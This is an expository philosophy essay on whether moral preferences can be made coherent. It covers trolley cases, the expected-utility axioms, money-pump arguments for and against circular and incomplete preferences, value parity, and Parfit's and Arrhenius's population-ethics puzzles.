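# Whether human moral preferences can be made coherent, and what consistency in AI judgements would reveal

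## What it means for moral preferences to be coherent

A preference ranks one option above another, and a moral preference ranks options by how right or good they are. People's moral preferences often clash, and philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what the clashes mean. Some think they are errors that a person could remove by thinking harder. Others think people value several things that can't be combined into a single ranking. Large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer written questions, provide a new kind of evidence because they may apply a moral or legal rule more uniformly than people do.

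The best-known clash involves a runaway trolley. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the example in 1967, in a paper about abortion, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, set out the two versions that matter here. In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case there is no side track. The bystander is standing on a bridge next to a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Now imagine someone who believes all of the following:

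- Switch: the bystander may turn the trolley.
- Footbridge: the bystander may not push the man.
- Numbers: whether an act is permissible depends on nothing but how many people die and how many live.

These three beliefs cannot all be true. Both acts kill one person and save five, so Numbers implies that they are either both permissible or both impermissible. But the other two beliefs together imply that only one of the acts is permissible. Giving up any one of the three beliefs removes the conflict.

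Someone who drops Footbridge accepts that the bystander may push. Thomson reported that everybody she asked said he may not, but the public is more divided. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. Since everyone answered both questions, at least 30% on average must have chosen to turn the trolley but not to push. These people contradict themselves only if they also believe Numbers.

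Dropping Switch is the less obvious repair, and Thomson eventually made it, though not in order to keep Numbers. According to an Oxford University Press summary of her later argument, she gave the bystander the further option of turning the trolley onto himself. Nobody is required to give up his own life for the five, though doing so would be admirable. But a bystander who turns the trolley onto the workman instead is sacrificing someone else to do his own good deed, and Thomson thought this wrong. She reasoned that if so, turning the trolley onto the workman is also wrong when the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. That last step is easy to doubt, and philosophers have done so. In the introduction to *The Trolley Problem*, a later essay collection, Lillehammer reports that William FitzPatrick thinks she should not have changed her mind, and that Frances Kamm still holds that the bystander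 may turn the trolley.

The remaining repair is to drop Numbers and say that something besides the death count matters. This was Thomson's position in 1985.

The exact wording of Numbers affects which beliefs conflict. Many people who say that "only the number of deaths matters" mean something stronger, that one must always bring about the fewest deaths. That principle contradicts Footbridge by itself, so giving up Switch would not remove the conflict. With either wording, logic shows that at least one belief must be given up, but gives no reason to choose one over another.

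### Four demands that go by the name of consistency

The person in the trolley example holds contradictory beliefs, meaning they cannot all be true together. But people who complain of inconsistency often mean a different failing, and a good deal of confusion comes from not distinguishing between these failings.

Consistent application of a rule requires giving the same verdict on cases that do not differ in any respect relevant under the rule. A traffic warden who tickets every car parked over the line, including her brother's, applies the rule consistently, even if the rule is silly. Stability requires giving the same verdict on the same case at different times. A set of preferences is coherent, in the sense used by economists and decision theorists, if the preferences jointly satisfy certain formal conditions.

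A person can meet one of these demands and fail another. Suppose a doctor has to rank three patients for a single donated liver. She puts Ann ahead of Ben because Ann is sicker, Ben ahead of Cal because Ben has waited longer, and Cal ahead of Ann because Cal is younger. If she gives the same three answers every month for a year, her preferences are stable, but they are not coherent because they run in a circle. Her answers contradict one another only if she also believes that "should come ahead of" can never run in a circle. Her colleague ranks patients strictly by age in January and strictly by need in February, so his preferences are coherent within each month but unstable over the two. Nobody can tell whether the first doctor treats like cases alike until she says what her rule is.

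### The formal conditions

Decision theorists write A ≽ B when a person judges option A to be at least as good as option B. If she judges A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If she judges both to be true, she is indifferent, written A ∼ B.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers:

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

So far, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person's preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function if and only if they are transitive and complete.

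Transitivity rules out the doctor's circle:

If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Not everyone accepts that preferences must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that different features of the options can matter in different comparisons. If speed stands out when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C, he sees no reason why the three judgements should be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. If the comparison changes what an option is like for the person choosing, Broome says, she should describe the option differently; otherwise, its value should stay the same. A more practical defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument, according to which a person with circular preferences will accept a series of trades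 that leaves her worse off for certain.

Completeness requires a person to have a view about every pair:

For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

Completeness is a demanding requirement. *Preferences*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who cannot say which she would prefer, the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of one particular friend. If she were indifferent, any slight improvement to one option would make her prefer it. If a slight improvement leaves her just as unable to choose, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Some gaps close once the person learns more or thinks longer, but others may never close because she has no way to compare the two losses. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the missing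 preferences could be filled in without breaking any condition that rationality does require, above all transitivity.

The two conditions still to come concern lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on known chances. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common:

If A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p.

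The French economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people violate independence, though it looks hard to deny in the abstract. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble. The two options pay the same as each other on those tickets both before and after the change, so independence requires people to ignore the change. People who choose this way often have the sensible explanation that ending up with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure. It is still disputed whether their choices are mistaken or independence is the wrong requirement.

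Continuity requires that no outcome be so bad that a small enough chance of it is never worth taking:

If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

Someone who thinks that no chance of killing an innocent person, however tiny, could be worth a minor convenience will break this condition. The usual reply is that nearly everybody behaves otherwise. People cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which carries a very small chance of death. (The reply works less well for people who say that they may risk their own lives this way but not other people's.)

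In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connected these four conditions to a simple formula. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if they can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales, so its values indicate how far apart the options are as well as how they rank.

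We can measure how bad a person considers one death by assigning "nobody dies" a utility of 1 and "five people die" a utility of 0, then finding the gamble between them that she considers exactly as good as one certain death. If that gamble has an 80% chance that nobody dies and a 20% chance that five people do, one death has a utility of 0.8 for her. The expected number of deaths in the gamble is one (0.2 × 5), so she weighs every death equally. If she instead requires a 90% chance that nobody dies, one death has a utility of 0.9, and she gives the risk of five deaths more than proportional weight. Both attitudes satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The preferences of a sadist who ranked more deaths above fewer could satisfy them too, because coherence in this sense concerns only how preferences fit together, not whether they are good.

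It follows that the person who would turn the trolley and would not push the man may be perfectly coherent. Suppose she ranks the outcomes like this:

one dies by diversion ≻ five die ≻ one dies by pushing.

A utility function that assigns these outcomes 2, 1 and 0 represents her preferences. The same answers become incoherent if we describe the outcomes only as "one dies" and "five die", because she then prefers one death to five in the first case and five deaths to one in the second, and no single ranking allows both.

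This translation also hides a gap between verdicts and rankings. A ranking of acts from better to worse does not by itself settle what a person is allowed to do. Thomson imagined a surgeon who has poisoned five patients and can save them only by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. If the surgeon does not operate, he will have killed five people, which is worse than killing one, but Thomson thought he still may not operate.

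### Who decides which cases are alike

If outcomes could be described as finely as anyone liked, the axioms would forbid nothing. The doctor with the liver could say that "Ann when the alternative is Ben" and "Ann when the alternative is Cal" are different options, and her preferences would no longer form a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes this point against people who try to escape the axioms by redescribing outcomes. He proposes counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This blocks the easy escapes, but to apply it to the trolley cases, we must first decide whether it is irrational to care how the one person dies, which is most of what the parties were already arguing about.

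Lawyers have met the same difficulty with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which goes back to Aristotle. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued that the maxim has lasted so long because it has no content. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so a judge needs a further principle to decide which likenesses count. Johnson (2018), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, examined formal versions of the maxim drawn from Aristotle, H. L. A. Hart, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, and concluded that it never gives a moral reason for any particular decision. According to *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, when courts follow precedent, they deliberately treat cases that differ as if they were alike, because doing so serves other goals.

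Philosophers have disagreed about which differences between the switch and the footbridge matter morally. Foot compared a trolley driver with a doctor who could save five patients by killing one person, and she distinguished the cases by arguing that killing is worse than letting die. The driver kills someone whichever way he steers, so he may as well kill fewer people. Thomson gave the counterexample of a bystander who kills one person if he throws the switch but only lets five die if he doesn't. She thought he may still throw it.

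Another possible difference is that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. Thomson objected with a case in which the side track loops back to the main line and the lone workman is heavy enough to stop the trolley. The five then survive only because the trolley hits him, yet she could not believe that a few extra yards of track made it wrong to throw the switch. Awad and colleagues also mention that pushing, unlike throwing the switch, takes physical force against a person. But Thomson thought it just as wrong to wobble the handrail the man is leaning on so that he falls. Force may help explain why people recoil from pushing, but not justify their reaction.

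In 1985, Thomson argued that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and does so by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning the trolley would not wrong the workman if it happened to miss him, whereas shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The account fits the verdicts well, but Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting an existing threat should have this special status. A critic could therefore fairly suspect that she had fitted the principle to the verdicts.

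Bodlović and Kudlek (2024), in *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, judge the same pair of answers much more harshly. In their view, people who approve of the switch because it saves more lives, but object to the push in the footbridge case, fail to reason coherently across morally similar cases unless they can justify a moral difference between redirecting and pushing. It is reasonable to ask for that justification, but calling the cases "morally similar" is also a moral claim and needs just as much defence. The two verdicts can't be called inconsistent until someone has shown that the difference between the cases should not matter.

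Two questions remain. Can people remove the conflicts among their moral preferences without giving up something they were right to care about? And if an AI's verdicts are free of those conflicts, is that evidence that human values were inconsistent, or only that whoever built and trained the AI had already decided which differences between cases matter?

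## The argument that incoherent preferences are irrational

The doctor who put Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cal and Cal ahead of Ann may see nothing wrong with her answers, since she has a good reason for each. The best-known argument that she is making a mistake is the money-pump argument. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) describes it as having two steps, first that someone with circular preferences can be exploited, and second that someone who can be exploited in this way is irrational. Philosophers have disputed both steps.

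### A pump for preferences that run in a circle

Suppose the director of a small charity can pay for one of three rescues after a flood. Whichever she chooses, she will have $20,000 left, which she will spend on blankets for the survivors.

| Plan | Lives saved | Children among them | Years since the place last had help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Valley | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| Island | 20 | 10 | 9 |

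She cares about all three columns, and thinks that a longer wait gives a place a stronger claim. Between any two plans, she prefers the one that does better in at least two columns. She therefore prefers the coast to the valley (more lives, longer wait), the valley to the island (more lives, more children) and the island to the coast (more children, longer wait). She always prefers more blankets to fewer, but a few blankets would never change which of two plans she prefers.

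She has booked the coast, and the company that owns the boats charges $1,000 to change a booking.

1. She changes from the coast to the island and has $19,000 left.
2. She changes from the island to the valley and has $18,000 left.
3. She changes from the valley to the coast and has $17,000 left.

She has paid $3,000 to get back to the plan she started with, and the company can now repeat the process. The fee could be in anything she cares about, not just money. The loss wouldn't matter to her if she didn't care about blankets.

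This version works only against people who don't look ahead. Suppose the director knows all the offers in advance, and knows that refusing one ends the series. She can see that if she changes from the island to the valley, she will then pay to change to the coast. That would leave her with the coast and $17,000, which she likes less than the island and $19,000. So she accepts the first change, refuses the second, and pays a single fee for a plan she prefers to her original one. If the company can profit only by surprising her, her losses show only that she lacked information, which isn't irrational.

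Gustafsson's reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* is to put the fee first. In a sequence that he devised with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the director again starts with the coast and knows everything that is coming:

1. She can pay $1,000 to keep the coast, and the company will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can change to the valley for free, which also ends the offers.
3. If she refuses again, she can change to the island for free. If she refuses this too, she keeps the coast and all her money.

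She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take the island, because she prefers it to the coast. The second offer is therefore a choice between the valley and the island, and she would take the valley. That makes the first offer a choice between the valley and the coast with $1,000 less, and she prefers the coast even at that price, so she pays. She could have kept the coast for nothing by saying no three times, but she paid because she looked ahead.

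Critics of earlier sequences pointed out that the agent must trust herself to choose sensibly even after she has done something irrational, which is a lot to assume. Here the director's payment ends the series, so the agent needs to trust herself only at points she could reach without doing anything irrational. Gustafsson can also make the loss as large as he likes by adding more rounds, provided that having slightly less money never changes the agent's preferences.

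She could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then doing so, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six versions of it and focuses mainly on the third offer, when the island is free and she prefers it. If she refuses anyway, she acts against a preference that already takes into account everything she cares about. If making the plan has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants the island, she has avoided the loss by giving up her circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to get her to do. If making the plan has left her unable to accept, she had a way to bind herself that was not among the options in the original problem.

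She might instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being a victim, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because by the third offer nobody can exploit her any longer and her reasons for the plan no longer apply.

These replies depend on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. The director may remember everything, and the principle implies only that the options she has passed up are not, in themselves, reasons for or against anything she does next. Some readers have therefore been not quite right to complain that it amounts to assuming an agent with no memory.

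Even so, the principle can seem wrong for ethics, where the past often matters. Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it over. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, apparently because of a branch of the decision that is no longer open. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat through a fair toss is a different outcome from her simply being handed it. The same answer covers promises. A director who has told people on the coast that help is coming has a reason to refuse the island, since choosing it would let them down. She does not seem to have that reason if she only made up her mind in private and now thinks the island is the better plan. Gustafsson's argument is therefore the stronger one for circular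 preferences.

### Gaps are harder to exploit

Suppose the director must choose between the coast rescue, which saves thirty lives, and a clinic that would save the sight of two hundred children. She can't say either is better, and an extra $1,000 for one of them would not help her decide. So she has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on incomplete preferences, uses pizza toppings to show why no utility function can represent such a gap. Someone has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and none between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three toppings would have the same utility, and they couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

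In the simplest pump for a gap, the director swaps the rescue for the clinic, then swaps the clinic for the rescue with $1,000 less. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with something worse than she started with. But nothing compels her to make them. She might stop at the clinic, in which case the company has only exchanged one booking for another.

Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, but uses it to argue that the first trade is irrational. If the two trades together are irrational, at least one of them must be irrational on its own. It can't be the second, because by then she can no longer choose the rescue and keep all her money. So it must be the first. And since what is rational now can't depend on what she will do later, the first trade is irrational even if she would have stopped at the clinic. A rational person with gaps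 in her preferences must therefore never give up an option when she might go on to choose a worse version of it and has nothing better to gain.

He then turns this caution against her:

1. She can pay $1,000 to keep the rescue, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2,000 to keep the rescue, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can change to the clinic for free, and the offers end.
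4. If she refuses that, she can change to the clinic for $1,000, or keep the rescue and all her money.

At the fourth offer she could rationally choose either option, so she might pay for a clinic she could have had for free. The cautious choice at the third offer is therefore to take the free clinic. At the second offer she chooses between the clinic and the rescue with $2,000 less, and again might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she could pay $2,000 for the rescue when she could have had it for $1,000. The cautious choice at the first offer is therefore to pay the $1,000, even though she could have kept the rescue for nothing.

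Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for this argument and six for the one against circular preferences, although one of the ten only defines what a gap is. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a claim popular among people who worry about advanced AI, that certain theorems show any agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or end up with less than it could have had. He objects that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, for instance, concerns which preferences a utility function can represent, not exploitation. Money-pump arguments like this one do concern exploitation, but they rest on assumptions that a person can reject.

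Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a director who has given up the rescue for the clinic will refuse the rescue with $1,000 less. In the four-offer sequence, she won't pay $2,000 once she has refused to pay $1,000, and she won't pay for the clinic once she has refused it for free. She ends up with either the rescue or the clinic and pays nothing.

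The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided she knows the offers, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. With foresight, she gives up an option only if she could later choose something that isn't worse than it. Suppose the policy then ruled out B, because B is worse than the A she gave up, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every option left to her after giving up A would then have been worse than A, so she would never have given it up.

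Someone with circular preferences can't escape this way, because the policy can make her choose against her own preferences, which it never does to someone with gaps in her preferences. When the company offers our first director the island for free, she has already turned down the valley, which she prefers to the island. The policy therefore forbids her to take the island, and she must keep the coast, although she prefers the island to it.

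Thornley's policy does violate Decision-Tree Separability, since it makes past refusals count. Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, which tells you to follow a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument about gaps would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. The free clinic is gone by the fourth offer, so he can't see what would be irrational about paying for the clinic then. But Thornley needs only that the director may follow the policy and knows that she will. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain how she will choose when she prefers neither option, and replies that his argument makes no assumption about what she believes. This makes his conclusion harder to accept, because it means the director should pay $1,000 to protect herself from a mistake she knows she won't make.

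Thornley's critics have mostly raised other objections. One gave a short proof that an agent has no circular preferences if it can put a price on every switch and no series of switches can drain it of money. Thornley accepted the proof, but it rules out only circular preferences, and an agent who can price every switch has no gaps in its preferences to begin with. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that avoiding needless losses does imply maximising some utility function. Thornley replied that the essay considers only agents who judge each trade by itself and refuse it if the new option is worse in any of the ways they care about. Such agents do lose out. If they are offered the clinic now and the rescue plus $1,000 afterwards, they refuse the clinic and never get the $1,000. An agent who looks ahead can accept both trades.

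*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule of this kind, on which an agent compares whole plans, with the aim that she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A commenter on the paper objected that the rule merely moves the narrowing of the agent's options to the very beginning. The worry is that an agent who must keep respecting her earlier choices will come to act as if the gaps in her preferences had closed. That could matter a great deal to someone who wants to build a machine whose gaps last. It is less of a problem for the director, who can act as if she had ranked the rescue above the clinic without believing that it is better.

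Gambles pose a more serious difficulty for gaps. In an example adapted from Caspar Hare, a coin toss decides what a donation to the charity will pay for. Under the first scheme, heads pays for the rescue and tails for the clinic, with an extra $1,000 either way. Under the second, heads pays for the clinic and tails for the rescue, with nothing extra. The first scheme seems clearly better, since it gives the same chances of the same projects and more money. But if the coin lands heads, the director has no preference between the rescue with an extra $1,000 and the clinic, and the same is true of the two outcomes if it lands tails. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the principles behind these two judgements. Under one, she must prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. Under the other, she need not prefer one gamble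 to another if, however the coin lands, she would not prefer its outcome. These principles conflict for the director, though they never would for someone with complete preferences.

Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms assume completeness, so they depend on whether gaps are irrational. Circles are only one way to violate transitivity. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C, and as Mongin notes, the classic money pump doesn't work against her. Gustafsson can deal with such cases, but only once he has ruled out gaps. His arguments for independence and continuity also assume completeness, and he describes the one for continuity as only "almost" a money-pump argument. If Thornley is right about gaps, only Gustafsson's argument against circles still works without further support.

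### Some gaps may be correct

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many gaps need no excuse because they are accurate. In *Hard Choices* she describes a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient may judge that neither is less painful. Shortening the headache by a day would improve that option but need not make it the better choice, so the original options were not equally bad either.

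Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this relation parity and presents it as a fourth way two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. She thinks people find this puzzling because they picture values as weights on a scale, where one side must be heavier unless the two are level. If the rescue and the clinic are on a par, the director's gap is correct, and ranking them would be a mistake.

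According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some other philosophers accept the patient's reaction but explain it by saying that one option is better and people can't tell which. Chang replies that a patient has special authority over what hurts her more. This is persuasive about pain but much less persuasive about moral choices, since the director has no such authority over whether thirty lives matter more than the eyesight of two hundred children. Chang adds that people can be certain enough to act without having knowledge, as when they are sure that they turned off the kitchen lights. But she grants that this certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are high, as they are in a flood.

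John Broome attributes such gaps to vagueness. He thinks there may be no fact about which option is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This is nearly as good a defence of the director as parity, because there is no definite ranking that she has failed to notice. Her gap would be a shortcoming only if it came from ignorance, and then she should find out more, because choosing an order just to have one wouldn't make her any less ignorant.

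Chang also argues that such options are comparable at all. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and she thinks one small step can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", much like the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. The director doesn't need to settle this dispute, since her gap would be correct whether the rescue and the clinic are on a par or can't be compared.

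People who believe in gaps still have to explain why a person shouldn't drift into something worse through a series of reasonable choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who chooses a career in music over one in law. She later switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, but no worse than her career in music, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Nien-hê Hsieh answers that success in a career depends on staying with it. Chang holds that a person who commits herself to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stick with it. Broome's answer is closest to Thornley's policy. Whoever chooses law over music has, in effect, also chosen law over any worse career in music. She may change her mind, and even end up worse off, without being irrational, but she has to disown the earlier choice. It would be puzzling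 to endorse both choices at once.

### Whether the loss is the fault

Few charities ever meet a boat company that knows their preferences and wants their money, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether people are rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. If certain preferences would force a person into an irrational choice in some possible situation, he counts those preferences as irrational in every situation. He does not claim that avoiding circular preferences is useful in practice.

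This suggests that the loss is only a symptom. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis making the same point about people whose degrees of belief would lead them to accept bets that are certain to lose. Lewis said that swindlers are rare and that anyone who saw one coming could refuse to do business with him. He thought the real trouble with people who have such beliefs is that they hold contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

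If the loss is a symptom, it should be possible to describe the fault without mentioning trades. Gustafsson tried this in 2013 by offering all three options at once. Whether the director chooses the coast, the valley or the island, she prefers another plan. Levy objects that her preferences between pairs do not settle what she would prefer among three. He borrows Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather go mountaineering than stay at home, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Given all three, he can happily choose Rome. One could say that Maurice's preferences aren't really circular, because staying at home out of cowardice is a different option from just staying at home. But Levy argues that even people who can't redescribe their options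 in this way may have different preferences when all three are available.

Levy is right that the director would not contradict herself, but the director's position is still uncomfortable in a way that Maurice's is not. Suppose that when she has three plans to choose from, she follows a separate rule of saving the most lives, and so picks the coast. People on the island could fairly ask why their plan was better than the coast's when those were the only two, but not once the valley was added. The alternatives can affect how cowardly it is to choose a particular holiday, but it is hard to see how the option of rescuing the valley weakens the island's claim. If she can't explain that, then whichever plan she picks, she must tell some of the people she leaves behind that she thought their rescue was better.

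She doesn't have this problem with the rescue and the clinic. Neither is worse than the other, so she can choose either without passing up something better. If the problem with circular preferences is that every choice is worse than some alternative, gaps in preferences don't create that problem.

### Which preference to give up

The researcher Katja Grace has raised a doubt that applies even to circular preferences. Losing $3,000 for nothing is bad by the standards of someone whose preferences are already coherent. But by the director's own standards, each of her three changes was an improvement worth more than its fee. Why should she reform her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements that add up to it?

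Grace suspects that someone with even slightly incoherent preferences in effect values almost everything equally. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They will trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, or the reverse, and by repeating such trades they can reach almost any combination of apples and dollars without ever feeling worse off. Grace says such a person can judge that it would be better to become more coherent, but can equally judge that it would be better to become less so. She adds that real people with slightly incoherent preferences don't seem to value everything equally, and that people seem to get more coherent over time. She presents all this as an open question.

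Part of the answer may be that incoherence need not spread so far. The two prices of an apple imply that everything is worth the same only if indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, and an incoherent person may not accept that it does. The director can also keep her preference for the coast and $20,000 over the coast and $17,000, because nothing she cares about favours the second. Each of her other comparisons involves giving up something that matters, whether lives, children or fairness to those who have waited. She therefore has a reason, by her own standards, to mind the loss and to distrust at least one of the preferences that led to it.

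That doesn't show which preference she should change. If she decides that the coast is better than the island, her ranking becomes coast, valley, island, which is the order of lives saved. If she moves the valley above the coast, she gets valley, island, coast, the order of children saved. Moving the island above the valley gives island, coast, valley, the order of time spent waiting. Each change gives the same ranking as considering only one of her three concerns, and she had good reason to care about all three. She could try to weigh them against one another, but the money pump doesn't supply the weights. Or she could conclude that none of the three plans is better than any other. Her preferences would then have gaps instead of a circle, and the case against gaps is much weaker.

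## Moral convictions that cannot all be kept

The charity director's preferences ran in a circle because she compared plans by a crude rule, and a better way of weighing her three concerns would have removed the circle. In other conflicts, people who know every relevant fact and have thought about the cases for years still find that they hold convictions that can't all be true. The most closely studied examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that differ in both how many people live in them and how good their lives are. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the central puzzle, the mere addition paradox, in 1984.

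### Three worlds

Suppose we can measure each person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, with a number. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 people at 100, 100 people at 10 | 11,000 | 55 |
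| B | 200 people at 60 | 12,000 | 60 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and another hundred people whose lives are worth living. Their existence doesn't seem to make the world worse, so many people judge that A+ is no worse than A. B has more total welfare than A+, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. Yet B also seems worse than A, because everyone in A has a wonderful life and nobody in B does.

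If A+ is no worse than A, then by completeness it is at least as good. B is better than A+, so by transitivity B is better than A. That contradicts the judgement that B is worse.

Someone could accept that B is better than A, but the same reasoning then applies to B. If we double the population again by adding people at a tenth of the existing level of welfare, and then bring everyone to 60% of the existing level, total welfare rises by a fifth. After nine such rounds, there are 51,200 people with a welfare of about 1 each. Parfit started from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, and reached the result that some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion, and pictured the final world, Z, as having little left to enjoy but muzak and potatoes.

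The first step is the obvious one to question. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) reports comments in which Parfit himself doubted that adding people is harmless when their lives are only just worth living. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes a version of the argument in which the newcomers also benefit the people already there. For example, the original hundred might be at 101 in A+ instead of 100. Anyone who still thinks A+ is worse than A must accept that a change can make the world worse even though it benefits everyone already alive and adds only lives worth living.

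This puzzle arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not just for utilitarians, who think that only welfare matters (Arrhenius and Andersson, *The Repugnant Conclusion*, 2022).

### A proof that something has to go

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that giving up the harmlessness of mere addition does not end the trouble. His theorem of 2000 leaves that principle out and uses six others:

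- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the one with the better-off people is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- No extreme priority: there is some number of people with very high welfare such that adding them, along with one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing, is at least as good as adding equally many people in all whose lives are barely worth living.
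- No repugnant conclusion.
- No sadistic conclusion: it is never better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living.
- No anti-egalitarian conclusion: a population in which everyone is equally well off is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

Arrhenius proved that no complete and transitive ranking of populations based only on people's welfare satisfies all six. Five worlds are enough to show how they conflict. Here, 100 counts as very high welfare and anything from 1 to 4 as very low.

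| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| Flat | 20,200 people at 2 |
| Unequal | 200 people at 100, 20,000 people at 1 |
| Marred | 200 people at 100, one person at −1 |
| Modest | 100 people at 100, 101 people at 4 |
| Crowded | 100 people at 100, 20,100 people at 3 |

Flat is at least as good as Unequal, because the two are the same size and Flat has equality and a slightly higher average (2 against 1.98). Unequal is at least as good as Marred, since otherwise it would be better to add one person with a bad life than 20,000 people with lives worth living. Marred is at least as good as Modest if we suppose that a hundred very happy people are enough to make up for one slightly unhappy one. (If they aren't, the principle guarantees that some larger number is, and we can enlarge the worlds to match.)

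We can show that Modest is at least as good as Crowded. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, some very happy population must be at least as good as any population with very low welfare. Suppose the hundred people at 100 are such a population. Then they are at least as good as 20,200 people at 4. That larger population is at least as good as Crowded, because Crowded is unequal and has a lower average. So Crowded is no better than the hundred alone. Now suppose Modest were worse than Crowded. Then it would also be worse than the hundred alone, so adding 101 people at 4 would be bad. But by the addition principle, adding 20,100 people at 3 would be at least as bad, so Modest would not be worse than Crowded, which contradicts the supposition.

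By transitivity, Flat is at least as good as Crowded. But both have 20,200 people, and everyone in Crowded is better off than anyone in Flat, so Crowded is better by dominance.

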